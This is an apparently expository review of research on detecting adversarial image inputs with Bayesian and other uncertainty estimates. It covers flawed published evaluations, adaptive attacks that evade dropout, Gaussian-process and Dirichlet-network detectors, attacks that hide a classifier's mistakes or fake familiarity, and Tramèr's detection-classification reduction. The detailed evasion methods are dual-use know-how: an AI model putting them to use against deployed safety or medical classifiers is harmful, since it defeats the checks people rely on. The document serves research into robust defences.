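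The code also damaged the noisy images. Their pixel values ran up to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which erased most of the picture and made the noisy images look much alike. Their mutual information was then very low, and because they were negatives, these low scores raised the AUROC. Suppose that half of the negatives score below every adversarial image because of the clipping, and that the detector cannot distinguish the other, clean half from adversarial images. The AUROC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, slightly above the best result in the table, 0.73. Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM's AUROC was near 0.5 against negatives made in the same way. But a detector could score 0.73 with little ability to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones.

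The remaining error weakened the attacks by applying a softmax twice. Standard attack software is written for a network's raw outputs and applies a softmax to them. Bayesian neural networks average probabilities, so their outputs have already been through a softmax. The second softmax turns a confident prediction of (0.99, 0.01) into (0.73, 0.27), so the attack uses predictions that are less confident than the network's own.

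After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy should rise as adversarial images are removed if the detector works, but it stayed level or fell. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. They didn't publish corrected AUROCs to replace the figure of 0.73, but their curves show no evidence that the detector worked.

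The other claims they checked concern whether Bayesian networks resist attacks, not whether they detect them, so an error in one kind of claim should not count against the other. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had argued that, given unlimited data, the gradient of a Bayesian network's average prediction vanishes on the data manifold, which would leave gradient attacks with no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues object to the experiments but don't dispute the theory. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient for the averaged prediction, which weakened the attack. Very large raw outputs also overflowed and set many gradients to exactly zero, and the code again applied softmax twice. The reported accuracy under PGD attack on MNIST was 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for variational inference. With the errors corrected,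 it was 2.2% and 0.07%.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their code attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average, used steps far larger than the whole perturbation budget, and made the same mistake of applying softmax twice. Correcting these errors mattered less here because the networks were already weak. At a budget of 0.3, the corrections lowered accuracy under PGD from 3.6% to 0.04%.

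### Four inference methods under PGD

A bug in one favourable result doesn't show that detection fails in general, so Feng and colleagues ran their own tests on four kinds of Bayesian network. These used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with the functions that networks compute rather than with their weights. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. PGD took 40 steps against the averaged prediction and ignored uncertainty. It reduced accuracy to 7% or less in every case, about the same as for ordinary networks.

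Detection was measured by average selective accuracy. This is the network's accuracy on a half-clean, half-adversarial set after the most uncertain r% of inputs are rejected, averaged over r = 0, 1, …, 99. Random rejection gives about 50% if the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong.

Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the best possible value and 12.5% as the worst, assuming that accuracy changes in a straight line until half of the set is gone. Accuracy actually follows a curve. If a perfect detector has removed 25 adversarial images from a set of 100, the network is right on 50 of the remaining 75, which is 66.7% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. Adding up the whole curve gives limits of about 84.4% and 15.6%. The difference is small, but it means that some of their networks did about as badly as possible.

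| Data | Method | Average selective accuracy, FGSM | Average selective accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 75.0% | 35.3% |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 88.5% | 38.8% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, weights | 62.0% | 30.7% |
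| FashionMNIST | Variational, functions | 69.6% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 82.4% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 85.2% | 20.8% |

The measure combines detection with classification accuracy, which is why some FGSM figures are above 84.4%. The function-space network still classified 42% of the FGSM-altered MNIST digits correctly, and those count as successes even if the detector never flags them. PGD leaves few such images, so its column is closer to a measure of detection alone.

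Under PGD, all three approximate methods fell far below 50%. They rejected clean images before adversarial ones, even though the attack was not designed to lower uncertainty.

HMC stayed above chance on MNIST, at 63.2%, although Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing. This gives weak support to Smith and Gal's hope that a better approximation to the posterior would detect more attacks. However, HMC did no better than chance on FashionMNIST, and its networks had only about 100,000 parameters, so they provide little evidence about large classifiers.

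All these figures use predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues dropped mutual information because it had shown no advantage on the cats and dogs data. Measures of disagreement worked best against PGD in the deep-ensemble experiments described earlier, but there PGD attacked one network out of ten, whereas here it attacked the average. Mutual information results for the HMC networks would still be useful.

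### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Feng and colleagues also attacked semantic-shift detection, the task of recognising images from outside the training classes, at which Bayesian uncertainty usually does well. They mixed familiar images with an equal number of foreign ones, giving clothes to the digit classifier, digits to the clothes classifier, and house numbers to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Any label predicted for a foreign image is already wrong, so they aimed the attack at the uncertainty itself, which makes this a different test from the fixed attacks above.

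Without an attack, average selective accuracy was between 75% and 84%, close to the best possible. After PGD altered the foreign images, it fell to between 15% and 21% for the approximate methods and to 45–47% for HMC. On CIFAR-10, all three methods ended at about 15.3%, essentially the minimum. They assigned almost every altered house number a lower uncertainty than almost every real CIFAR-10 photograph, so a system with this detector would reject the photographs and classify the house numbers as animals or vehicles.

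### Images that fool classifiers without an attacker

Some results labelled "adversarial" do not involve an attack. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, tested their method on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. The photographs belong to classes the network has learnt, but they are unaltered, so they are not adversarial inputs in the sense used so far.

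The method, QUAM, is still interesting for detection because it goes looking for disagreement instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. Given a trained network with weights w and a new image x, it searches for a change δ to the weights that

maximises KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x, w + δ)), subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w + δ | D) ≤ γ

The method looks for a second network, the "adversarial model" of the title, that explains the training data almost as well as the original but gives a very different answer for x. The search resembles an attack that changes the weights instead of the picture. If such a network is easy to find, the original prediction deserves little trust. A single search tended to find the same alternative repeatedly, so Schweighofer and colleagues ran a separate search for each class, pushing the network towards that class.

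"Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models" (QUAM) tested how well uncertainty separates ImageNet-A from ordinary ImageNet photographs. QUAM had an AUROC of 0.872, an ensemble of ten networks of different sizes 0.874, and Monte Carlo dropout 0.827. An ensemble whose members shared everything but the last layer had an AUROC of only 0.686. QUAM also changed only the last layer, which suggests that searching for different last layers can produce useful disagreement, but that retraining the layer a few times doesn't. The search took around 45 seconds of processor time per image.

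These scores are better than most of those for attacks, but there are reasons not to expect attacks to be detected as well. The entropy of a single network gave 0.792, so even without a Bayesian method, predictions were less certain on these photographs than on ordinary ones. PGD tends to make predictions more certain instead. Schweighofer and colleagues also tuned QUAM's settings on ImageNet-A itself. At the threshold that caught 95% of the ImageNet-A photographs, QUAM flagged about 47% of the ordinary ones and the large ensemble about 38%, which few applications could tolerate.

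*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examines whether detectors for out-of-distribution inputs also catch adversarial ones. It covers 16 detectors that compute a score from an already trained classifier, using its internal features, raw outputs or probabilities. The attacks targeted only the classifier and were not adapted to the detectors. Lorenz and colleagues rate two detectors as partially robust and none as fully robust.

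Both of the partial successes measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes, much as Feinman and colleagues' density score does. One of them was also the only detector of the sixteen that its developers had originally tested on adversarial inputs. The standard benchmark for such detectors omits these inputs, so a detector can top the rankings without anyone knowing how well it handles them. Lorenz and colleagues want every new detector to be tested on at least a common set of fixed attacks.

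### Testing a batch instead of a single input

The batch-normalisation error in the cats-and-dogs code suggests that information from a group of images can help detect an attack that no single image reveals. A defender can use this deliberately by testing many inputs together.

If clean uncertainty scores follow a bell curve and an attack raises them by a fifth of a standard deviation, a detector that looks at one image at a time has an AUROC of only 0.556. If the detector instead averages the scores of 400 images, its AUROC for telling altered batches from clean ones is 0.998, because the random variation in each average is 20 times smaller than in a single score.

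A defender who has enough clean images can also set the false-alarm rate in advance. The defender pools the new batch with a clean one, splits the pool at random many times, and raises the alarm only if the real difference in uncertainty is larger than the difference in 95% of the random splits. If both batches come from the same source, false alarms occur about 5% of the time at most, however the scores are distributed. If the test looks for a difference in either direction, the defender doesn't have to guess whether the attack raises or lowers uncertainty.

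But a batch test only checks whether a group of inputs differs from clean data. Unlike a per-input alarm, it can't identify which of 400 images to reject. If the attacker has altered only 4 of the 400, the average moves by 0.002 standard deviations and the AUROC drops to 0.511. The test will also react to harmless changes, such as a new camera. It suits a defender who is worried about many altered inputs from one source, but it would miss a single altered road sign or medical scan.

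### Why the scores range so widely

Attack strength makes the largest difference of any factor that can be measured with everything else held fixed. In Feng and colleagues' table, average selective accuracy is 24 to 64 points lower under PGD than under FGSM on the same network and data. Part of the drop occurs because FGSM leaves some answers correct, but the uncertainty signal also reverses, with the approximate methods going from above chance under FGSM to well below it under PGD.

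The effect of the dataset is harder to isolate, because researchers change the network and the budget along with it. Feinman and colleagues detected attacks less well on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but nearly as well on house numbers as on MNIST. MNIST may be unusually easy because many pixels near the edge are black in every training image, just as the coordinate x₂ was always zero in the toy classifier. An attack that changes these pixels produces an image unlike any of the training images, so the sampled models can disagree about it. Natural photographs have few such pixels. Smith and Gal chose photographs because many earlier defences had worked on MNIST and then failed elsewhere.

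Including noisy images among the negatives (the inputs that are not attacks) can raise or lower a detector's score. The test becomes harder and more informative when the noise raises uncertainty, because a detector that merely reacts to unusual pixels will then produce false alarms. It becomes easier when the noisy images are assigned almost no uncertainty, as in the faulty code. An AUROC measured against clean images alone is therefore not comparable with one measured against a mixture of clean and noisy images.

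Finally, a detector may have been trained on the same attacks it is later tested on. Feinman and colleagues criticised an earlier detector for this, because nobody knows how well the training attacks represent future ones, but they also trained their own logistic regression on the attacks that appear in their results. It had only three parameters, a weight for each of its two scores and a constant, so it could hardly memorise individual attacks. However, the weight on variance determines whether high or low variance counts as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, BIM raised variance for most images when it stopped at the decision boundary and lowered it for almost all of them when it continued. A detector trained only on the first version could therefore have learnt the wrong sign for the second.

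## What happens when the attack also targets the uncertainty estimate?

An attacker who knows about the detector has two conditions to meet. The model must misclassify the altered input, and the uncertainty of its prediction must not exceed the threshold τ. If η is the change to the input x, ŷ the class that the model predicts, y the correct class and U the uncertainty score, the attacker's problem is to

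minimise ‖η‖, subject to ŷ(x + η) ≠ y and U(x + η) ≤ τ

A fixed attack solves the same problem without the second condition. Adding a condition can never make the smallest solution smaller, so the protection a detector gives is the extra distortion it requires, meaning how much larger the attacker's change has to be.

The toy classifier's two models compute the scores 4x₁ + 3x₂ and 4x₁ + x₂. Suppose an attacker starts from (1, 0) and can change only x₂. The averaged prediction changes class just below x₂ = −2, where predictive entropy is at its highest and almost any threshold would catch the input. To bring the entropy back down to the clean input's 0.090, the attacker must move x₂ to about −7.3. A detector with a threshold of 0.090 therefore stops an attacker with a budget of 5 but not one with a budget of 8.

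Besides hiding a wrong prediction, an attacker might have two other goals. One is to raise false alarms by pushing U above τ for clean inputs that the model classifies correctly, which makes the system withhold correct answers or overload its human reviewers. The other is to make an out-of-distribution input look familiar by pushing U below τ for something that belongs to none of the model's classes. Both are simpler than hiding a wrong prediction because they only require changing the uncertainty, whichever class the model predicts.

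### What the attacker has to know

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten recently proposed detectors and distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector and does not adapt the attack to it. An attacker with perfect knowledge (the white-box case) has the classifier, the detector and all their parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute, attack it, and hope that the attack transfers to the real system.

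A Monte Carlo dropout detector randomly switches off different units on every run, so even a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the network, can't know in advance which ones. The attacker must therefore find an input that fools versions of the network that the detector has not yet sampled.

### Hiding a wrong prediction from the dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout score of Feinman and colleagues' detector separately from its density score. They ran each image through the network 30 times with dropout on and flagged it if the summed variance of the probabilities exceeded a threshold. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of adversarial inputs from FGSM and a saliency-map attack, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner's own attack was stronger, but when it wasn't adapted to the detector, the detector still caught 75% of its inputs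 on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. That attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so it probably left many images near a decision boundary, where dropout runs disagree.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "flagged by the detector" as one more class to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting inputs. They attributed this to the attack's objective rather than to any strength of the detector. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, and this made the combined objective very hard to optimise using gradients.

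They then dropped the uncertainty score from the objective and searched for an input that many randomly drawn dropout versions of the network all assigned to the same wrong class. When the versions agree, their variance is small, so the attack does not need to minimize it separately. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector caught most adaptive attacks.

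The successful attack needed larger changes to the images than it would have without a detector. On MNIST, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. If pixel values span a range of 1, that length corresponds to a typical change of about five levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken, and in 2017 they called randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

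Carlini and Wagner attributed the extra distortion to the attacker not knowing which units dropout would remove. A transfer attack must also fool networks the attacker hasn't seen, and on CIFAR-10 a transferable adversarial input needs roughly four times the distortion of an ordinary one. If this explanation is right, inputs made in the white-box case should transfer well, and on MNIST they did. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different subsets of the data and attacked one of them. The resulting inputs fooled the other network 90% of the time, or 98% when the average distortion was raised to 4.23. Keeping the network's parameters secret therefore gave the defender little additional protection.

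The density score did worse overall. Evading it on MNIST took a distortion of 3.81, slightly more than for dropout, but the attacker needed only 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the score failed even against the fixed attack, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues meant the two scores to be used together, and these figures don't show how hard it is to evade both at once.

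### Confident, certain and wrong

Dropout only crudely approximates Bayesian inference, so a better-behaved model might be harder to deceive. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked a Gaussian process classifier, which places a probability distribution directly over functions instead of over the weights of a network. Its uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, whereas a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty can change so abruptly that the attacker's problem becomes hard to solve directly.

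They looked for the smallest change that satisfied

confidence(x + η) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + η) ≤ uncertainty(x)

where the confidence is in the wrong class. The second condition compares the altered input with the original and contains no threshold. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know τ, since any threshold that accepts the original input accepts the altered one as well.

The attack succeeded on every input in five two-class tasks, except that the confidence often reached only about 0.948. One task was to recognise spam, and the others were to tell apart two digits or two items of clothing. Where Grosse and colleagues reported the comparison, also requiring low uncertainty barely changed the size of the perturbation. For telling 3 from 8, the average perturbation was 0.029 when they required only high confidence and 0.030 when they also required low uncertainty. For 1 and 9,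 it was 0.053 in both cases.

Grosse and colleagues then tested the same inputs on models that the attack had not used. Accuracy fell for a Gaussian process with different training data, an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network. On clean data, the Bayesian network tended to be certain when it was right and uncertain when it was wrong. On the transferred inputs this pattern reversed, with many confident mistakes and some uncertain correct answers. The pattern did not reverse on inputs they had made against an ordinary neural network using Carlini and Wagner's attack at a high-confidence setting.

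For the Bayesian network, they measured uncertainty by the variance of the sampled probabilities. A confident average limits this variance, just as it limits mutual information. With an average of 0.95, the variance can be at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, whereas an average of 0.5 allows up to 0.25.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that such measures cannot serve as a defence. Their evidence for the transfer to Bayesian networks is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The Gaussian process was trained on only 750 examples, every task had two classes, and the paper gives histograms of uncertainty instead of detection rates. But the conclusion has some weight because it reversed an earlier one by the same four researchers. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) had reported that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial inputs in many settings. They withdrew that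 paper in January 2019 with the comment "Reasoning incomplete", explaining that a modified attack could get past the thresholds. In a later workshop talk, *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse again described Bayesian uncertainty as easy to fool once the attacker adapts the optimisation.

### Changing the confidence and leaving the label alone

An attacker can also hide a classifier's existing mistakes without causing new ones. Every classifier makes some mistakes on clean inputs, and a system that acts only on confident predictions relies on those mistakes having low confidence. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) raised the confidence of wrong predictions and lowered the confidence of correct ones without changing any predicted label, which both hides errors and causes false alarms.

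Suppose a classifier gets 78 of 100 pictures right, and its owner accepts only the 22 predictions with the highest confidence. Normally nearly all of those would be correct. If an attacker makes the classifier most confident in its 22 mistakes, every prediction the owner accepts is wrong. Accuracy over all 100 pictures is still 78%, so anyone who monitors accuracy sees no change.

These are roughly the proportions for EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, on ImageNet. The real attack fell short of this worst case. At the largest perturbation that Galil and El-Yaniv tried, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong, which is close to its error rate on all images, so accepting only confident predictions barely reduced the error rate. They also report successful attacks on deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns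 when to abstain.

An attack on the uncertainty estimate can change the input less than an ordinary attack does, because the input never has to cross a decision boundary. The attack can also succeed partially, since the uncertainty ranking gets worse as soon as one wrong prediction moves ahead of a correct one as the more certain. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the predicted labels and computes the changes using other networks.

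The attacker must know the correct label of each input to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this makes the attack hard to carry out at scale. This requirement is less of an obstacle in their example of a lender that grants loans only when its model is confident of repayment. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender could send in applicants who are sure to default.

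### False alarms and false familiarity

An attacker who ignores the label can try to raise or lower the uncertainty. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested both attacks on four kinds of Dirichlet network. EvNet is the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, and PriorNet is a prior network, which is trained on auxiliary outliers. DDNet is trained to reproduce the spread of predictions in an ensemble, and PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of an input. The paper measured uncertainty by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is high when the distribution is spread out.

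The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and had to distinguish its photographs from the house numbers in SVHN. In one experiment, Kopetzki and colleagues altered the photographs to raise the networks' uncertainty about them. In the other, they altered the house numbers to lower the networks' uncertainty. They report the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of selected inputs that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that is selected. The radius is the largest Euclidean length of the change to an input.

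| Network | No attack | Photographs altered, radius 0.1 | Photographs altered, radius 0.5 | House numbers altered, radius 0.1 | House numbers altered, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8% | 64.3% | 22.4% | 60.5% | 23.3% |
| PriorNet | 54.4% | 40.1% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 19.5% |
| DDNet | 82.8% | 71.4% | 28.9% | 72.0% | 20.8% |
| EvNet | 80.3% | 62.4% | 21.7% | 58.2% | 34.6% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows a typical change of only about two levels out of 255. At a radius of 4, several scores fall to a minimum of 15.4%. If the task is to find the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs among 26,032 images of house numbers, a completely reversed ranking would score 15.4% and random guessing about 28%. Most of the scores at a radius of 0.5 would then already be worse than chance.

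Raising and lowering uncertainty were about equally easy here, but Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found lowering it harder in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. They trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST by variational inference and used notMNIST, a collection of letters in the same format, as the unfamiliar data. Changing the digit images by a Euclidean length of 0.5 raised their entropy enough to make it nearly useless for recognising letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but changes of the same length still almost closed the gap in entropy between letters and digits.

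One possible reason is that an ordinary digit can become uncertain by moving towards any nearby decision boundary, whereas a letter has to become a convincing example of some digit. The two studies differ in data, network and uncertainty measure, so we can't tell from them which pattern is more general. The network that Arce and colleagues attacked also had just two hidden layers of ten units each.

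Their method is more general than earlier ones because the attacker can choose a whole target distribution π_A for the prediction, and then look for a permitted input x′ that minimises

KL(π_A ‖ p(y | x′, D))

To cause a false alarm, the attacker uses a target with equal probabilities for all classes. For false familiarity, the target puts all the probability on one class c, and the divergence reduces to −log p(c | x′, D). A fixed attack aimed at class c already minimises this loss, so an attacker who reduces it far enough needs no new objective to evade a detector based on predictive entropy.

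The same approach works for regression, where the model predicts a number. There it also shows when uncertainty is hard to raise. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance σ², the predictive variance is

xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x + σ²

where the matrix Λ grows with the amount of training data. The attacker controls x but not σ², so only the first term, the epistemic part, can change. With independent inputs, unit noise and a standard prior, this term is roughly ‖x‖²/(n + 1) after n training points. Raising the total variance from about 1 to 4 takes an input of length 5.7 if n is 10, but one of length 55 if n is 1,000. Arce and colleagues accordingly could raise the variance after training on few data points but not on many, unless the input variables were strongly correlated. Correlated variables leave some directions almost unexplored even in a large dataset, and those directions give the attacker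 somewhere to go.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) compared several uncertainty methods under attacks that reduce uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct. The most effective attack strengthened whichever class the model already favoured. On CIFAR-10, this lowered variance and entropy without reducing accuracy.

Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and altered the unfamiliar ones. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a deep ensemble of five networks rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Monte Carlo dropout was the most robust method when the network had also used dropout in training, and deep ensembles were the least robust. This surprised Ledda and colleagues, because ensembles usually perform well. The difference is probably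 because an ensemble's five members are fixed, so the attacker can optimise against the exact networks that will process the input, whereas dropout draws new ones each time. This would fit Carlini and Wagner's account of why dropout was hard to evade. It also suggests that the properties that make an ensemble informative on ordinary data don't protect it from an attacker who can inspect it.

Ledda and colleagues also attacked segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, and minimising the variance directly did not remove it. Making the network label the entire picture as background did, because a picture without objects has no edges. They illustrate this with only two pictures, but in a medical scan the equivalent would be a missed tumour and an uncertainty map with no areas marked for a doctor to check.

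### How much does evasion cost?

Defenders can reply that an attack doesn't have to be impossible for a detector to be worth having. If evading the detector takes larger changes, more computation or more knowledge, some attackers will fail or give up. The measured increases in distortion vary a good deal:

| Detector or score | Data | Detector ignored | Detector evaded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
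| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.1 |
| Second network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.3 |
| Dropout variance | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 |
| Feature density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.9 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 |
| Gaussian process uncertainty | MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 1.0 |

The first five rows come from Carlini and Wagner. The last comes from Grosse and colleagues, who used a different scale and whose baseline attack already required high confidence. The defence did best with dropout variance on CIFAR-10. But a large ratio helps only if the attacker runs into some limit, and the changes there were so small to begin with that they were still invisible at five times the size. On MNIST the ratio was lower, but the changes were nearly visible because they had started out larger.

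There is also no clear evidence that dropout forces a transfer attacker to make larger changes to the input. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner needed a distortion of 5.1 for a 98% success rate when they transferred attacks between two networks without a detector, and 4.23 for the same rate with the dropout detector. The attacks and training sets differed, so this doesn't mean that dropout made the task easier, but the changes needed for transfer may already be large enough to defeat it.

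An attack designed only to change the prediction can also lower the uncertainty, and so evade the detector without targeting it. Kopetzki and colleagues ran fixed PGD attacks on Dirichlet networks and used uncertainty to distinguish the altered CIFAR-10 images from an equal number of clean ones. On their measure, random guessing scores 50% and a completely reversed ranking scores 30.7%. At a radius of 4, PostNet scored 31.2% and DDNet 31.4%, so almost every altered image had lower uncertainty than almost every clean one. Ledda and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a method that measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest class centre. Moving an image towards the centre of a wrong class both changes the prediction and lowers the uncertainty.

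PostNet did much better on a table of electric-motor measurements. It scored 99.0% against the same fixed attack at a radius of 4, and 99.4% when the attacker instead tried to make unfamiliar measurements look familiar. At a radius of 0.5, the scores were only 36.9% and 32.1%. Density estimates tend to work better on tables than on images, so a detector for tabular data may catch large changes but miss small ones.

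The computation an attack requires is a weak deterrent. Against the sampling methods, Ledda and colleagues used 150 steps with 30 sampled predictions each, or 4,500 passes through a network for one image, along with the gradients. Their defender used 100 passes per image, but a defender has to check every input. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, the defender makes 100,000 passes for each attack. The attacker needs much more computation when each posterior sample is slow to produce, as with Markov chain methods such as HMC. Arce and colleagues identify this sampling as the main computational burden of their attacks.

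Limited knowledge can hinder the attacker more, but it doesn't always. In one of Arce and colleagues' experiments, a Bayesian network predicted the quality of wine from 11 measurements, and the attacker tried to make it produce a particular predictive distribution. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the network's architecture or had only a third of the training data. It worked considerably less well when the attacker knew only the seven least informative measurements. In a simpler regression problem, an attacker with different data and a different prior never raised the uncertainty, however large the permitted change. Arce and colleagues consider secrecy a partial defence at most.

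### Training against attacks on uncertainty

Defenders can try to make such attacks harder by training on them. When Kopetzki and colleagues did this, their networks became more reliable on either familiar or unfamiliar images but less reliable on the other kind. They checked the results with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies a radius within which no change can alter the majority result. At the lowest noise level, an ordinary PriorNet gave correct and certified results for 83.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs, which were familiar, but only 3.7% of house numbers, which were not. After training on attacks against its uncertainty estimate, the figures were 1.1% and 99.2%, because the network now classified almost every image as unfamiliar. Training on random noise gave a better balance for PostNet, at 63.3% and 93.4%, but no network did equally well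 on both.

Researchers have more recently tried to stabilise the prediction and its uncertainty together. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several established forms of adversarial training made classifiers harder to fool but worse at ranking their remaining mistakes by uncertainty. They instead train a network that outputs Dirichlet parameters α_k, using perturbations that change these parameters as much as possible, and penalise the difference between its outputs for clean and perturbed inputs.

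They prove that if an attack changes the logarithm of each parameter by at most ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1.22, so a class with probability 0.9 stays at or above 0.74. The attacker then couldn't change the label or move the entropy very far. However, the proof only assumes that the changes stay within ρ. Training reduces the largest changes that PGD finds on the training images, but a stronger attack or a new image might still produce a larger one.

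Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods achieved. Their main comparison averages results on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks on the predicted label. This is an easier test of the uncertainty estimate than the one that defeated the dropout detector, because AutoAttack targets only the label.

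## Is detecting an adversarial input easier than classifying it correctly?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the two tasks are closely tied, because one can turn any detector that withstands changes of size ε into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. Detection nonetheless looks easier, since a detector only has to reject an altered picture of a dog, whereas a robust classifier has to work out that it still shows a dog.

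### From a detector to a classifier

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Requiring a correct label on x rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2 if it labels every input within ε/2 of x correctly.

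The new classifier first runs the detector on the input, x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one the detector accepts, x′, and outputs the detector's label for x′.

Suppose an attacker made x̂ by moving x a distance of at most ε/2. The search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other point x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

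d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within ε of x. Since x′ is within ε of x and the detector accepts it, its label is correct. So if the detector is robust on 90% of inputs at distance ε, the classifier is robust on at least 90% of inputs at distance ε/2.

In a one-dimensional example, the inputs are numbers, with a clean input of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. A detector labels everything up to 2 as A and everything from 8 upwards as B, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at ε = 7 because a move of 7 takes 0 only as far as 7 and 10 only as far as 3, and it rejects both. If an attacker moves 0 to 3.5, the detector rejects the input, so the classifier searches within 3.5 of that point, from 0 to 7. The only points the detector accepts in that range are those from 0 to 2, which it correctly labels A. If the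 attacker could move 0 to 5, the search would run from 1.5 to 8.5 and might return either label.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Suppose the detector accepted an altered input x̂, within ε of x, that the classifier labels wrongly. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector cannot accept x̂. The detector also rejects every clean input within ε/2 of a decision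 boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### What the reduction leaves open

Nobody could run the new classifier in practice. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, it would have to search all the permitted changes to 3,072 numbers for a point the detector accepts, which is intractable for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out fast robust detectors, even if there are no fast robust classifiers.

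The theorem gives a way to judge claims of robust detection. A detector said to be 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would yield a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, whereas the best classifier trained without extra data in 2021 reached about 79%. The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. People recognise slightly altered pictures without trouble, so robust classifiers presumably can exist.

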